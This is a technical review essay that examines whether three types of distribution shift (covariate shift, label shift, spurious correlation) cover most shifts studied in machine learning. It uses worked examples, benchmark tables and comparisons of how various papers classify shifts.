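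Retraining the last layer of the second network on balanced data then added 6 points on Waterbirds and 19 on CheXpert, so better pretraining had removed much of the problem in the bird photographs but left more of it in the X-rays. Part of the difference is probably that the Instagram photographs resemble the bird photographs more than the X-rays. The type of shift may also contribute. With better features, a network can recognize a clearly visible bird without guessing from the background. An ambiguous X-ray still leaves the diagnosis in doubt, and the prediction then depends on how common disease was in the training data.

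## Shifts the three types leave out

Jiang and Teney build every mixture by changing the sizes of groups already in the source. Real targets can differ from the source in other ways. They may contain groups that the source lacks, or the same groups may look different. The labels may change meaning, and the target may keep changing while the model is in use.

### Unseen attribute values

In an unseen-attribute shift, an attribute value such as a snowy background occurs in the target but never in the source, so there are no source examples of it to reweight. Two models could agree on every picture with water or land, while one recognizes all the birds on snow and the other recognizes none. They would have the same weighted training error under any weights and the same worst-group error on the training set, so minimizing either error would not favor the better model.

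Yang and colleagues tested rebalancing on three datasets of this kind. ImageNetBG changes the backgrounds behind familiar objects, NICO++ tests models on combinations of object and setting that are missing from the training data, and Living17 tests them on animal subtypes that are missing from it. Rebalancing the classifier and rebalancing the representation each lowered average worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points compared with ordinary training (ERM).

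A loss of 0.4 points is too small to count as harm, since ERM's accuracy on NICO++ had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across three runs. The results for each dataset are more informative. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM, class reweighting, and CRT, which retrains the classifier on balanced classes.

| Dataset | ERM | Classes reweighted | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
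| NICO++ | 35.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 31.1 |

Reweighting did not change the results for ImageNetBG and Living17 at all, probably because the classes in these datasets were already equally common, so every weight was 1. Their training sets divide evenly into 20,334 images per class for ImageNetBG and 2,340 for Living17. Rebalancing also could not supply the missing images. If the classes were equally common, CRT's gain of 3.4 points on Living17 must come from something other than rebalancing, perhaps the second round of training.

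To do better on snow, a model needs other data or an assumption about what snow changes. When Wiles and colleagues ranked 19 methods under unseen data shift, pretraining and standard image augmentation most consistently performed best. Pretraining adds outside images, while augmentation relies on an assumption. For example, randomly recolouring a picture helps only if colour doesn't affect the label. Recolouring was essential on two datasets of simple objects but lowered accuracy on tumour slides.

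An unseen value also matters only if the model's predictions respond to it. On dSprites, a dataset of simple drawings, every method perfectly recognized the colours of shapes that were missing from training. When the task was instead to recognize shapes in unseen colours, not every method was perfect.

Some progress has come from learning several decision rules at once. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) keeps a trained network's features fixed and replaces its last layer with many small classifiers. Each classifier has one prototype per class, a point in feature space, and favours the class whose prototype is nearest. Training penalises similarity between prototypes of the same class and gives each classifier a different class-balanced sample. The final prediction averages the classifiers' outputs.

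To tell cows from camels, one classifier might use grass versus sand, while others use a hump or a spotted coat. A cow on a beach would mislead the first but not necessarily the rest. To and colleagues report that the method often beat earlier ones on nine of the datasets from Yang and colleagues, and that unseen attributes were among the cases where it did well. That qualifies the 2023 conclusion that existing methods had made no progress on this type. The method still depends on enough of the rules working in the new setting, which no one can confirm from the training data.

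### Missing combinations of familiar values

Sometimes every attribute value occurs in training and only a combination is missing. In one version of Spawrious, for example, bulldogs appear in the desert only in the test set. A model then has more information than it would if one of the values were missing entirely. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) defines extrapolation as a case in which a function's values under the training conditions determine its value under a new one. It covers experiments that disturb a system in several ways, where the aim is to predict the effect of a combination of disturbances from their separate effects.

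In the bird example, suppose some feature averages 1 for landbirds on land, 3 for waterbirds on land and 4 for landbirds on water. If the effects of bird and background add up, the average for waterbirds on water is 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. If they interact, perhaps because swimming birds hide their legs, the true average may be far from 6, and we can't tell this from the other three averages.

*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) describes theoretical work on the conditions that make such predictions possible and how the predictions fail when those conditions are not met. In practice, the studies from 2020 and 2021 that Wiles and colleagues review found that learned representations did not reliably recombine properties once the combinations became complex.

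Unlabelled target data can partly make up for a group missing from the source. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, consider a source with three of the four groups, for example one without waterbirds on water. Every bird on water in that source is a landbird, so a model trained on it would give any bird on water a zero chance of being a waterbird. The paper assumes that P(X|Y, A) is the same in source and target, and that the background of each target picture is known.

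The target pictures with water are a mixture of two groups. If s is the share of waterbirds among them, then

Q(x|water) = s · Q(x|waterbird, water) + (1 − s) · P(x|landbird, water).

The target pictures give the left side, and the source gives the distribution of landbirds on water. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a picture x with water shows a landbird is

(1 − s) · P(x|landbird, water) / Q(x|water).

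This needs no labelled picture of a waterbird on water, but it needs s, the share of waterbirds among the target's pictures with water. Suppose webbed feet are visible in 10% of the source's pictures of landbirds on water (some of them ambiguous) and in 50% of the target's pictures with water. These two figures don't determine s, which also depends on how often webbed feet are visible in pictures of waterbirds on water. If they are visible in 90% of those pictures, s is 50%. If they are visible in all of them, s is 44%, and if they are visible in only half, s is 100%.

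A further assumption can determine s. For example, s is 44% if we assume that a picture without visible webbed feet never shows a waterbird. Ying and colleagues estimate the shares by matching the distribution implied by the model to the observed one. Their method was more accurate than applying the source's probabilities unchanged or assuming plain label shift. They also warn that methods that make source and target features look alike may match the missing group to the wrong visible one.

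### New classes

A new class is a label value with probability zero in the source and positive probability in the target. Corrections for label shift don't work here, even though this could be called an extreme label shift. They all require either examples of each class or the model's predicted probability for it, and a new class has neither. If a fifth of the target belongs to a new class, a model that can only choose among the old classes is wrong at least a fifth of the time.

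A new class can also spoil the estimates for the old ones. Suppose that a model flags 70% of pneumonia patients, 5% of healthy people and 40% of patients with a new lung disease. If 10% of the target patients have pneumonia and another 10% have the new disease, the model flags

0.70 × 10% + 0.40 × 10% + 0.05 × 80% = 15%

of them. The confusion-matrix method then estimates a pneumonia prevalence of (15% − 5%)/(70% − 5%), or about 15%, because it attributes the extra flags to pneumonia.

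Researchers treat the arrival of new classes as a separate set of problems with their own methods. As Ying and colleagues explain, out-of-distribution detection tries to flag unfamiliar inputs before a model makes a confident mistake. Zero-shot learning tries to name the new class without labelled examples, using descriptions that relate it to familiar classes. For instance, a model that has never seen a penguin might recognize one from the description "a black and white bird that stands upright". Neither approach follows from changing the proportions of known groups.

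### Groups that change appearance

The proportions of the groups can also stay the same while the examples in them change:

Q(Y, A) = P(Y, A), but Q(X|Y, A) ≠ P(X|Y, A).

A hospital may buy a new scanner, a camera lens may get dirty, or people may start to write the same insults in new slang. Jiang and Teney's three degrees don't reflect these changes because they are calculated only from the number of training examples in each group. Their selector would recommend the same training method whether or not the target images were blurred. Jiang and Teney conjecture that the selector can handle new but related shifts within the range it was trained on, but say they can't guarantee this beyond that range.

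*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* measures the effect of such changes by altering only the smallest group in three familiar datasets. In CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, but all of those in the test set do. In Colored MNIST, the test images in the smallest group are rotated 90 degrees. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after the change.

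| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, changed | Colored MNIST, original | Colored MNIST, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 89.3 | 59.8 | 73.1 | 65.9 |
| LISA | 89.3 | 60.6 | 73.3 | 42.9 |
| DFR | 80.7 | 50.3 | 59.8 | 28.0 |
| PDE | 91.0 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 65.3 |
| Hierarchical method | 90.4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

All five methods use group labels. LISA blends training images, DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data, and PDE starts with a balanced set and gradually expands it. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on CelebA would be a lower bound on its overall accuracy if only the groups' shares could change. With glasses in that group's pictures, its worst-group accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Its average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 92.4%, because the group makes up about 1% of the data. Some of the drop may have occurred because pictures with glasses are inherently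 harder to classify.

Results changed less on the third dataset, Waterbirds, where the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. GroupDRO scored 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the original test with its mislabelled species corrected. How much a shift hurts therefore depends heavily on what changes within the group.

The hierarchical method in the last row moves each training image in the network's feature space, up to a limit, in the direction that raises its loss most. The limit is ε/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the image's group and ε is a setting. In Waterbirds, the limit for a waterbird on land is about eight times that for a landbird on land, because its group is much smaller. This protects against changes that reweighting cannot imitate, but only if the real change resembles a small movement in feature space. The method still lost 18 points on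 CelebA.

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists differences between scanners as a cause of both covariate shift and conditional shift, where P(X|Y) changes. The same scanner change can be both. If a new scanner makes every image darker but each image still allows only one diagnosis, P(X|Y) changes but P(Y|X) can stay the same. If it does, the change is also a covariate shift in the strict sense, though not in the narrow sense that Jiang and Teney model. But if a shade of grey that indicated fluid on the old scanner indicates healthy tissue on the new one, P(Y|X) changes too.

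### The cost of finer attributes

Recording glasses as another attribute would turn the change in CelebA into a change in proportions, as the earlier repair did for the mix of species. But blond men with glasses would then be a group with no training images. This is a little better than the snow case, because the training set includes other people with glasses and lacks only the combination. For tumour slides, Wiles and colleagues make the hospital an attribute, because hospitals' equipment stains cells differently. A new hospital would be a value of that attribute that is missing from the training set.

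Finer attributes also leave fewer images in each group. Three more yes-or-no attributes would split the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set into eight groups averaging seven images each, so one mistake in a group of seven would change its error by 14 percentage points. Gradual changes such as blur are harder to divide into groups, because someone has to decide how many levels to distinguish.

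Allowing attributes to be as fine as one likes can also make the coverage claim true by definition. If the attribute were the whole image, each group would contain one image with one label, and its appearance could never change. Every possible shift, even one that flips all the labels, would then be a change in the groups' proportions. To help anyone prepare for a shift, the claim must be limited to a fixed set of attributes that someone could reasonably record before the shift happens.

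### Labels that change meaning

Suppose doctors diagnose a disease when a blood measurement exceeds 140, and a committee lowers the threshold to 126. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are above 140 and another 60 are between 126 and 140. The share of patients with the diagnosis rises from 10% to 16%, although no patient's measurement has changed.

A label-shift correction can't fix this, although the label frequencies alone make it look like a label shift. The correction never alters a prediction of exactly 0, and a patient at 130 has gone from certainly not having the diagnosis to certainly having it. The unlabelled measurements don't help either, because their distribution hasn't changed.

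Abdelsamea and colleagues call this concept shift and give revised diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines and outcome definitions as causes. Their definition requires only that P(Y|X) changes, so Colored MNIST is also a concept shift. In Colored MNIST, the link between colour and label changes, but the red images with label 1 contain the same mix of digits in training and testing. After the change of threshold, by contrast, 60 of the 160 patients with the diagnosis have measurements that nobody with the diagnosis had before. So P(X|Y, A) stays fixed when only the correlation between attribute and label changes, but not when the label changes meaning. A researcher with labelled target data can look for this difference by comparing training and target examples that have the same label and attribute.

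The remedies also differ. Ignoring colour can protect a model against a change in the colour correlation, but no choice of features protects it against a new threshold, because the old answer is now wrong for the same patient. Someone has to relabel the training data or, if the measurements were recorded, apply the new threshold to them.

Different annotators can have a similar effect. Wiles and colleagues represent their errors by a function c that turns the true label y into the recorded label ŷ. If the errors depend only on the true label,

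P(ŷ|x) = Σ c(ŷ|y) P(y|x),

where the sum runs over the true labels. Suppose that the annotators at one hospital wrongly mark 5% of healthy lungs as sick, and those at another mark 20%. An X-ray that clearly shows a healthy lung then has a 5% chance of the label "sick" in the source and a 20% chance in the target. Wiles and colleagues treat label noise as a condition of the experiment, separate from their three shifts, and found that varying it changed the ranking of methods fairly little. It becomes a shift of its own when the errors differ between source and target.

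Recording who labelled each example would turn this difference into a difference in the share of examples each annotator labelled, but only if the same annotators worked on both datasets. It can also be unclear which labels to trust. A model that follows the first hospital's practice would appear less accurate at the second hospital even if its diagnoses were more accurate than the labels there.

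### Measuring a concept shift

If the input determines the label, a common measure of concept shift is the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over the inputs, where f_S and f_T are the labelling rules of the source and target. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this measure fails when the target contains inputs that the source cannot produce. The source data determine f_S only on the source's support, so if the source cannot produce a bird on snow, f_S could take any value for that input.

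They avoid the problem by comparing each target input with source inputs near it. To find the pairs, they use entropic optimal transport, which looks for a cheap way to move the source inputs onto the target inputs and adds a penalty that spreads out the pairing. Their measure of covariate shift, S_cov, is the cost of this move, including the penalty. Their measure of concept shift, S_cpt, is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs. They prove that for a model h,

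target error ≤ source error + L_h L′ S_cov + L S_cpt.

Here L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with its input. L′ and L limit how fast the loss can change with the prediction and with the label. Both shifts can be estimated from data, but estimating S_cpt requires labelled examples from the target.

Chen and Xia applied their bounds to a public competition on predicting the temperature at which altered enzymes lose their stability. The data had 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. They used 60 families as the source and each of the other 120 as a separate target. The bounds followed the actual errors closely, and the large concept shift between families caused the predictions to fail. On PACS, a set of 9,991 images in different styles, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the test error.

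Their concept shift can be nonzero even when P(Y|X) does not change. Suppose a medical score always equals the patient's age, and all source patients are 40 and all target patients are 60. The relation between age and score is the same in both groups, so this is strictly a covariate shift. But the only possible pairing matches 40-year-olds with 60-year-olds, so S_cov is 20 years and S_cpt is 20 points. With absolute error as the loss, a model that predicts a score equal to age makes no errors on either group, yet the bound on its target error is 40.

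The measure is reasonable here because the source contains nobody aged 60, so its data cannot show that the rule still holds at that age. Calling this a covariate shift relies on knowledge from elsewhere. However, the measure cannot distinguish a changed rule from an unchanged rule at inputs far from the source data.

Randomness in the labels also biases the estimate of S_cpt, because the estimate compares individual labels rather than probabilities. If every patient in both hospitals has a 50% risk of a disease, two paired patients will have different outcomes half the time, so the estimate will be about 0.5 when the true value is zero. Chen and Xia prove that this bias disappears when the input determines the label, and they bound its size when it doesn't.

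The enzyme result is therefore good evidence that mutations with similar recorded features behave differently in different families. But the 20 recorded features may leave out something that differs between families, as the smokers' medical records did, so the result does not show that "temperature" has changed its meaning.

### Targets that change over time

A model in long use receives data from a sequence of distributions rather than a single target distribution. *Spurious Correlations in Concept Drift* (Lalletti and Teso, 2024) defines concept drift as a substantial change over time in the joint distribution P_t(X, Y). Despite its name, concept drift therefore includes changes in the inputs or the label frequencies as well as changes in P(Y|X).

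The earlier definitions apply to any two dates, with one as the source and the other as the target. If the prevalence of a disease rises from 10% to 30% while patients with and without it look the same as before, comparing the two dates correctly shows a label shift, but not how quickly the prevalence rose. If it rises steadily over ten months and a hospital updates its model every month, the prevalence the model assumes is never off by much more than two points. It is off by 20 points until the next update if the rise happens all at once.

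The type of shift can also depend on how long someone collects data. Suppose that a nature reserve takes 100 pictures in each of two seasons:

| | Waterbird, water | Waterbird, land | Landbird, water | Landbird, land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Both seasons | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Bird and background are independent in each season, with an odds ratio of 1. Compared with a balanced target, each season has a label shift and a narrow covariate shift but no spurious correlation. When the reserve pools the seasons' pictures, the labels and backgrounds are each evenly split, but the odds ratio is about 21, so the pooled set has only a spurious correlation.

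A spurious correlation can hide drift. Lalletti and Teso used drawings of figures with three possible shapes, colours and sizes, labelled by a rule that changed every 10,000 examples. One rule gave label 1 to small red figures, and another gave it to figures that were green or square. Switching between these two rules changed the label of 16 of the 27 possible figures. They then created a spurious correlation by giving label 1 to every green or square figure, whatever the current rule. With that correlation in place, the same switch changed the label of only two figures, which left much less change for a drift detector to pick up.

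In their tests with some types of model, a detector that monitors which features the model uses missed most of the drifts or reported them late. A new version has a person point out suspicious features, then retrains the model with those features scrambled. It found more of the drifts in time and needed 13 to 106 answers from the person over 40,000 examples. The researchers added the correlations artificially and call the experiments preliminary.

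### Targets that respond to the model

Sometimes using a model changes the target distribution. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers. Of the 500 with a savings account, 90% repaid their loans, and of the 500 without one, 60% did. The bank decides to lend only to people with an account. Of the next 1,000 applicants, 500 already have an account, and 400 of the others open one before applying, which doesn't make them any more likely to repay. Of the 900 applicants who now have an account, 690, or 77%, will repay.

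A correct comparison of the two sets of applicants shows that both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed. If opening an account had made people as reliable as the earlier account holders, P(Y|X) would have stayed at 90%, and this would have been a covariate shift. That is the case in which importance weights can correct for people's responses to a model, as in the earlier work on responsive decision subjects.

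But the comparison comes too late to help the bank choose its rule. The target distribution Q_h depends on the model h, so each rule the bank might adopt has a different target. On the old records, the repayment rate is 90% if the bank lends only to account holders and 75% if it lends to everyone. Once people respond to the rule, that 15-point advantage shrinks to less than two points. Testing several models on one fixed target set can therefore rank them wrongly, even if the set is recent.

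The three types do not fully describe adversarially chosen inputs. A spammer may reword a message until a filter lets it through. The message is still spam, so the meaning of the label has not changed, and the share of spam need not change either. A researcher who collects such messages can describe them as a group with a changed appearance. However, the spammer has fitted them to one filter, and another might catch them easily. Catching them would be little evidence that a new filter could stop a spammer who can test messages on it.

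Researchers can instead specify what an adversary can do and measure the error in the worst case. Worst-group error does this for an adversary who can change only the proportions of the groups. The hierarchical method from the CelebA experiment also allows small movements in feature space. This approach replaces a single target distribution with a set of possible ones and protects only against shifts within that set. The set may not include the shift caused by a spammer who switches from words to pictures of words.

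## How much of the published literature the three types cover

One could test Jiang and Teney's claim directly by sampling published experiments and checking whether the three types could have produced the shift in each. Existing surveys and benchmarks sort shifts by other criteria, and some use the same names for different things, but one can still make a rough estimate from them by first translating their categories into the three types.

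### A review of 619 language experiments

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language processing research, for papers with a form of the word "generalise" in the title or abstract. After removing papers that did not test generalization, they classified 619 experiments from 449 papers. A second annotator checked each classification, and a third helped when the first two could not agree. The published version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments.

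Their categories depend on which part of P(X) P(Y|X) changes:

| Category | Distribution of inputs | Label probabilities given the input |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Changes | Stay the same |
| Label shift | Stays the same | Change |
| Full shift | Changes | Change |
| Assumed shift | Nobody checked | Nobody checked |
| Multiple shifts | Shifts at several stages of training and testing | Shifts at several stages of training and testing |

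The vast majority of the experiments fall under covariate shift. Assumed shifts are also fairly common, and their share has grown. Hupkes and colleagues suspect this is because models now learn from huge text collections that are often not public.

Two of the names are easy to misread. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what is usually called concept shift. An ordinary label shift usually changes both factors, so they would call it a full shift. "Multiple shifts" means that the data change more than once, for instance between pretraining and fine-tuning and again between fine-tuning and testing. Both changes can be covariate shifts, so the term doesn't imply a mixture of types.

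Spurious correlation has no category of its own. HANS, a test set designed to expose models that use superficial rules to decide whether one sentence implies another, counts as a covariate shift. That is correct under the strict definition if the two sentences determine the answer.

The large share of covariate shifts is therefore weak evidence of how often studies change only the frequency of an attribute. The review also classifies studies by the kind of generalization they test, which is more informative. The most common kind, at more than 30%, is generalization to a new domain, such as from edited text to noisy posts on an internet platform. Tests of robustness come next, followed by tests on new tasks and on new combinations of familiar parts. Skewed groups and spurious correlations belong mainly to the robustness category. A new domain can contain words and styles that are missing from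 the training data, and changing the proportions of that data would not supply them.

Hupkes and colleagues also assume that a shift is covariate if the domain changes but the task does not, unless the paper specifies otherwise. They acknowledge that P(Y|X) may change too, and give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Adding the type of product to the input would make this a covariate shift again, much as recording who smokes did for the medical records. They also note that the real difference between two natural distributions is usually impossible to estimate.

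### Twelve datasets and the types they contain

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues allows a more direct count, because Jiang and Teney took their three types from its classification scheme. Yang and colleagues marked which of four types each of their 12 datasets contains. The table groups the datasets by their combination of types.

| Types in the dataset | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | MetaShift |
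| Attribute imbalance | MultiNLI, MIMIC-CXR |
| Class imbalance | MIMICNotes |
| Spurious correlation, class imbalance | CelebA |
| Attribute imbalance, class imbalance | CivilComments, CheXpert |
| Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | Waterbirds, CXRMultisite |
| Unseen attributes | ImageNetBG, Living17 |
| Unseen attributes, attribute imbalance, class imbalance | NICO++ |

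Nine of the 12 datasets contain only the types that Jiang and Teney kept. Five of those nine contain more than one type, so the claim would be much weaker if it excluded combinations. Attribute imbalance and class imbalance each occur in seven datasets, spurious correlation in four and unseen attributes in three.

Fewer datasets fit the form that Jiang and Teney's tool can build, which has exactly two labels and two attribute values. Only Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite do. MultiNLI has three labels, while CivilComments, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR have six or eight attribute values. A researcher could merge the eight identities in CivilComments into "mentions an identity" and "mentions none", but a model might then do badly on comments about one religion without this showing up in the results for either group.

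Nine out of 12 is the share for the datasets Yang and colleagues chose, not an estimate for the literature as a whole. They were studying subpopulation shift, so they had already excluded changes in what the labels mean or in how members of a group look. They also put together the four medical datasets themselves and adapted ImageNetBG, NICO++ and Living17 from other benchmarks. Adding three more datasets like those last three would lower the share from 75% to 60%.

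### Measuring diversity shift and correlation shift

Instead of assigning types by hand, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, estimated two quantities from the data. Diversity shift comes from feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, such as a style of drawing that appears only in the target. Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but go with different labels. For a feature value z, the definitions are

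D_div = ½ ∫ |P(z) − Q(z)| dz, over values that only one distribution can produce,

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(P(z) Q(z)) Σ |P(y|z) − Q(y|z)| dz, over values that both can produce,

where the sum runs over the labels. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either distribution. In principle, z includes only features that do not determine the label, such as the colour of a digit.

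The estimate takes three steps:

1. Train a network to tell whether an example, given together with its label, comes from the source or the target. Sample every label equally often.
2. Take eight features that the network computes and estimate how densely the source and target examples fill the space of those features.
3. Count regions where one of the densities is almost zero towards diversity shift, and regions where both are clearly above zero towards correlation shift.

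Ye and colleagues tested the method on versions of Colored MNIST, keeping the link between colour and label fixed in the source and varying it in the target. The last column below gives D_cor, calculated over the four combinations of digit and colour with the original dataset's 25% label noise.

| Colour flips in source | Colour flips in target | Estimated correlation shift | Calculated from digit and colour |
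|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 70% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agreement is very close, but the result depends on which features the network extracts. Using colour alone, as the definition requires, would give 0.80 in the first row.

Real datasets are harder to measure. The next table shows where Ye and colleagues placed 11 well-known ones.

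| Dataset | Main difference between source and target | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that made the tumour slides | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | Style of picture | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| OfficeHome | Style of picture | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 0.00 | 0.55 |
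| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs of the same classes | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between object and setting | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic versions of the same classes | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that earlier networks got wrong | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Some of these figures are hard to believe. Camelyon17's 1.07 is above the theoretical maximum and has an error of ±0.80. ImageNet-R replaces photographs with images such as paintings and cartoons, yet its diversity shift is only 0.06, compared with 0.81 for PACS, which mixes photographs with art and cartoons. ImageNet-V2 looks almost the same as ImageNet to a person, but its correlation shift is close to that of Colored MNIST. ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, so chance differences between the estimated densities may have raised its figure.

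Ye and colleagues conclude that most datasets have mainly one kind of shift, partly because researchers built them that way. For CelebA, Ye and colleagues selected 27,040 images so that hair colour and gender followed the usual pattern in 96% of one training environment and 92% of the other, while the four combinations of hair colour and gender were equally common in the test set. For NICO, they paired animals with forest and grass and vehicles with snow and beach, then reversed the pattern in the test set. Jiang and Teney's tool could produce both the CelebA and NICO shifts if NICO's four settings were merged into two. It could not produce a shift to a new hospital, camera location or style of picture, which is the kind of shift found in four of the seven datasets on which Ye and colleagues compared training methods.

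The two measures also cover only one of the types that Jiang and Teney model, spurious correlation. They miss label shift because every label is sampled equally often. A change in attribute frequencies alone scores zero on both measures, because every attribute value still occurs in both distributions and P(Y|A) has not changed. Ye and colleagues describe the three shifts of Wiles and colleagues as very similar to their own two, but their formulas have no counterpart to low-data drift.

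### How the training methods did

Ye and colleagues compared 15 methods with ordinary training (ERM). On each dataset, a method gained a point if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and lost a point if it was below. No method came out ahead on both groups of datasets:

| Method | Four datasets with diversity shift | Three datasets with correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
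| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |

These are the only methods that beat ERM on either group. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that the two kinds of shift may need different treatment, but the margins are small. VREx and GroupDRO each gained their only point on Colored MNIST, where they scored 56.3% and 32.5% against ERM's 29.9%. On CelebA and NICO, neither differed clearly from ERM. On PACS, ERM's error bar rounds to 0.0, so SagNet gained a point for scoring 81.6% against ERM's 81.5%. The results are stronger evidence that these methods seldom improved on ordinary training than that each kind of shift needs a different method.

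### Shifts in tables of records

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested more than 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the most common. They add that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shift, and that conclusions about which methods work may not hold when P(Y|X) changes.

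This finding is nearly the opposite of the language review's. The kind of data probably explains part of the difference, since records tend to leave out more of what determines the label than photographs or sentences do. The methods also differed. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined the shifts in their data, whereas Hupkes and colleagues mostly relied on what papers stated or what the field commonly assumes. Although Liu, Wang and colleagues used 86,000 model configurations, their finding about prevalence comes from only five datasets.

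Label shift and spurious correlation can both change P(Y|X), so a shift that changes it may still belong to one of the three types. Liu, Wang and colleagues also identify the regions of the input space where P(Y|X) changes most, but label shift alone would produce such regions. For example, a label shift that triples the odds of a label for every input raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but one of 5% only to 14%.

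The odds are a better test. If they change by the same factor in every region, label shift and covariate shift together can explain the change. If the factor varies with a recorded attribute, a changed correlation could be responsible. If it varies but not with any recorded attribute, a hidden variable may have shifted or the label may have changed its meaning. Only the first two cases would clearly support the coverage claim.

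### The same names for different shifts

*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), published in the same year as Jiang and Teney's ICML paper, also sorts the causes of distribution shift into three types: selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift. It divides selection bias into two kinds. Individual selection bias changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) fixed, so it is covariate shift in the strict sense. In group selection bias, the change comes from recognizable subpopulations, which is closer to what Jiang and Teney call covariate shift.

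Their opening example of selection bias is a program that learns to recognize chairs and bikes in photographs and then has to recognize them in paintings. One can describe this as selection by imagining a collection of all pictures from which only photographs were picked. But importance weighting, the first remedy they discuss for individual selection bias, only changes how much each photograph counts in training and can't supply the missing paintings.

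The table applies four of these schemes to the same changes. It assumes that every bird is clearly visible and that the labels are correct.

| Change from source to target | Jiang and Teney | Jeon and colleagues | Liu, Tang and colleagues | Hupkes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest backgrounds go from rare to common | Covariate shift | Low-data drift | Group selection bias | Covariate shift |
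| Waterbirds go from rare to common | Label shift | Low-data drift | Label shift | Covariate shift |
| Backgrounds stop matching the birds | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | Covariate shift |
| Paintings replace photographs | No counterpart | Unseen data shift | Individual selection bias | Covariate shift |

The last column has a single entry because a clear picture of a gull shows a waterbird in all four cases, so P(Y|X) never changes. If the birds were blurred, the second and third rows could become full shifts.

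The term "concept shift" is also used inconsistently. In 2026, Abdelsamea and colleagues used it for any change in P(Y|X), while Chen and Xia proposed a measure of it that can be above zero even when P(Y|X) stays the same. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for concept shift, so counting papers by the terms they use would group papers on a disease outbreak with papers on a new rule for diagnosing the disease.

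Papers also classify the same method differently. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Liu, Tang and colleagues present it as a remedy for individual selection bias, while Yang and colleagues list it among methods for neglected subgroups.

### Three readings of the claim

The narrowest version of the claim is about changes in the proportions of groups defined by the label and one known attribute. This version is correct, and we don't need a survey to show it, because the three types together can produce any two-by-two table of label and attribute with no empty cells, as long as every change in correlation counts as a spurious correlation. But it covers only a small part of the field. Five of Yang and colleagues' datasets have this two-by-two form, and three of the seven on which Ye and colleagues compared methods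 either have it or can be reduced to it.

Subpopulation shift in general is broader than the three types. The definition that Yang and colleagues use allows a group's share to be zero in the source, so it includes unseen attribute values and missing combinations, which the three types leave out.

Several attributes at once cause a further difficulty, which even the full scheme of Yang and colleagues does not avoid. To treat attributes separately, they assume that these are independent of one another, both overall and given the label, and multiply the factors

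P(a|y, x_core)/P(a|x_core)

for each attribute a. Take the earlier example in which waterbirds were mostly on water by day and on land by night, and suppose that the bird itself is hidden. Half of the waterbirds are on water, and so are half of all birds, which gives a factor of 1. The factor for time of day is also 1, so the product is 1 and suggests that the surroundings reveal nothing about the bird. In fact, 45% of the waterbirds are on water by day, compared with 25% of all birds, so the correct factor is 1.8.

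"Most" is defensible for subpopulation shift because nine of the 12 datasets support it, though the sample is small and hand-picked. "If not all" goes too far, since the other three contain a type of subpopulation shift that Jiang and Teney leave out.

On the widest reading, the literature includes everything that researchers call distribution shift. Whether the three types cover most of it depends on how "covariate shift" is defined. If the term means any change in the inputs that leaves P(Y|X) fixed, it includes new cameras, new styles and many new domains. The language review then supports the claim that the three types cover most shifts, at least for language and to the extent that its assumption about P(Y|X) holds. The tabular study suggests that this may not be true of tabular data. However covariate shift is defined, the three types do not cover everything, because some studies change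 the meaning of the labels or the task itself.

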